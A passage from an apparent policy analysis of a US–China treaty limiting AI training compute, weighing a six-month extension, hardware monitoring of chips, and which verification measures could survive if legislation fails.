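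The six-month extension would let every 10,000 chips in either country do another 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If companies had been pausing voluntarily since signature, it would also prolong their pause to month 24, past the point at which cooperation breaks down in Gan's main example. Cheaper monitoring could compensate for the extra time, so the commission should spend the first 18 months on network taps and power sensors as well as manuals.

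If China's Standing Committee refused instead, it would probably be because China's leaders had changed their minds, since China checks treaties against its own law before signing. More time would be unlikely to help, and the United States would have little reason to grant the extension.

In both cases, the governments could keep the incident channel, the declarations and the access to government sites, because none of these depends on the failed law. Anyone who shares Scher and colleagues' view of the risk would count this as a failure, because the companies training the largest models would still be free to continue. But if the inspectors stayed, they would have an unbroken count of at least the government's chips when a new bill came before the next Congress. The new law could still cover private chips if it applied to the period since the original signature.
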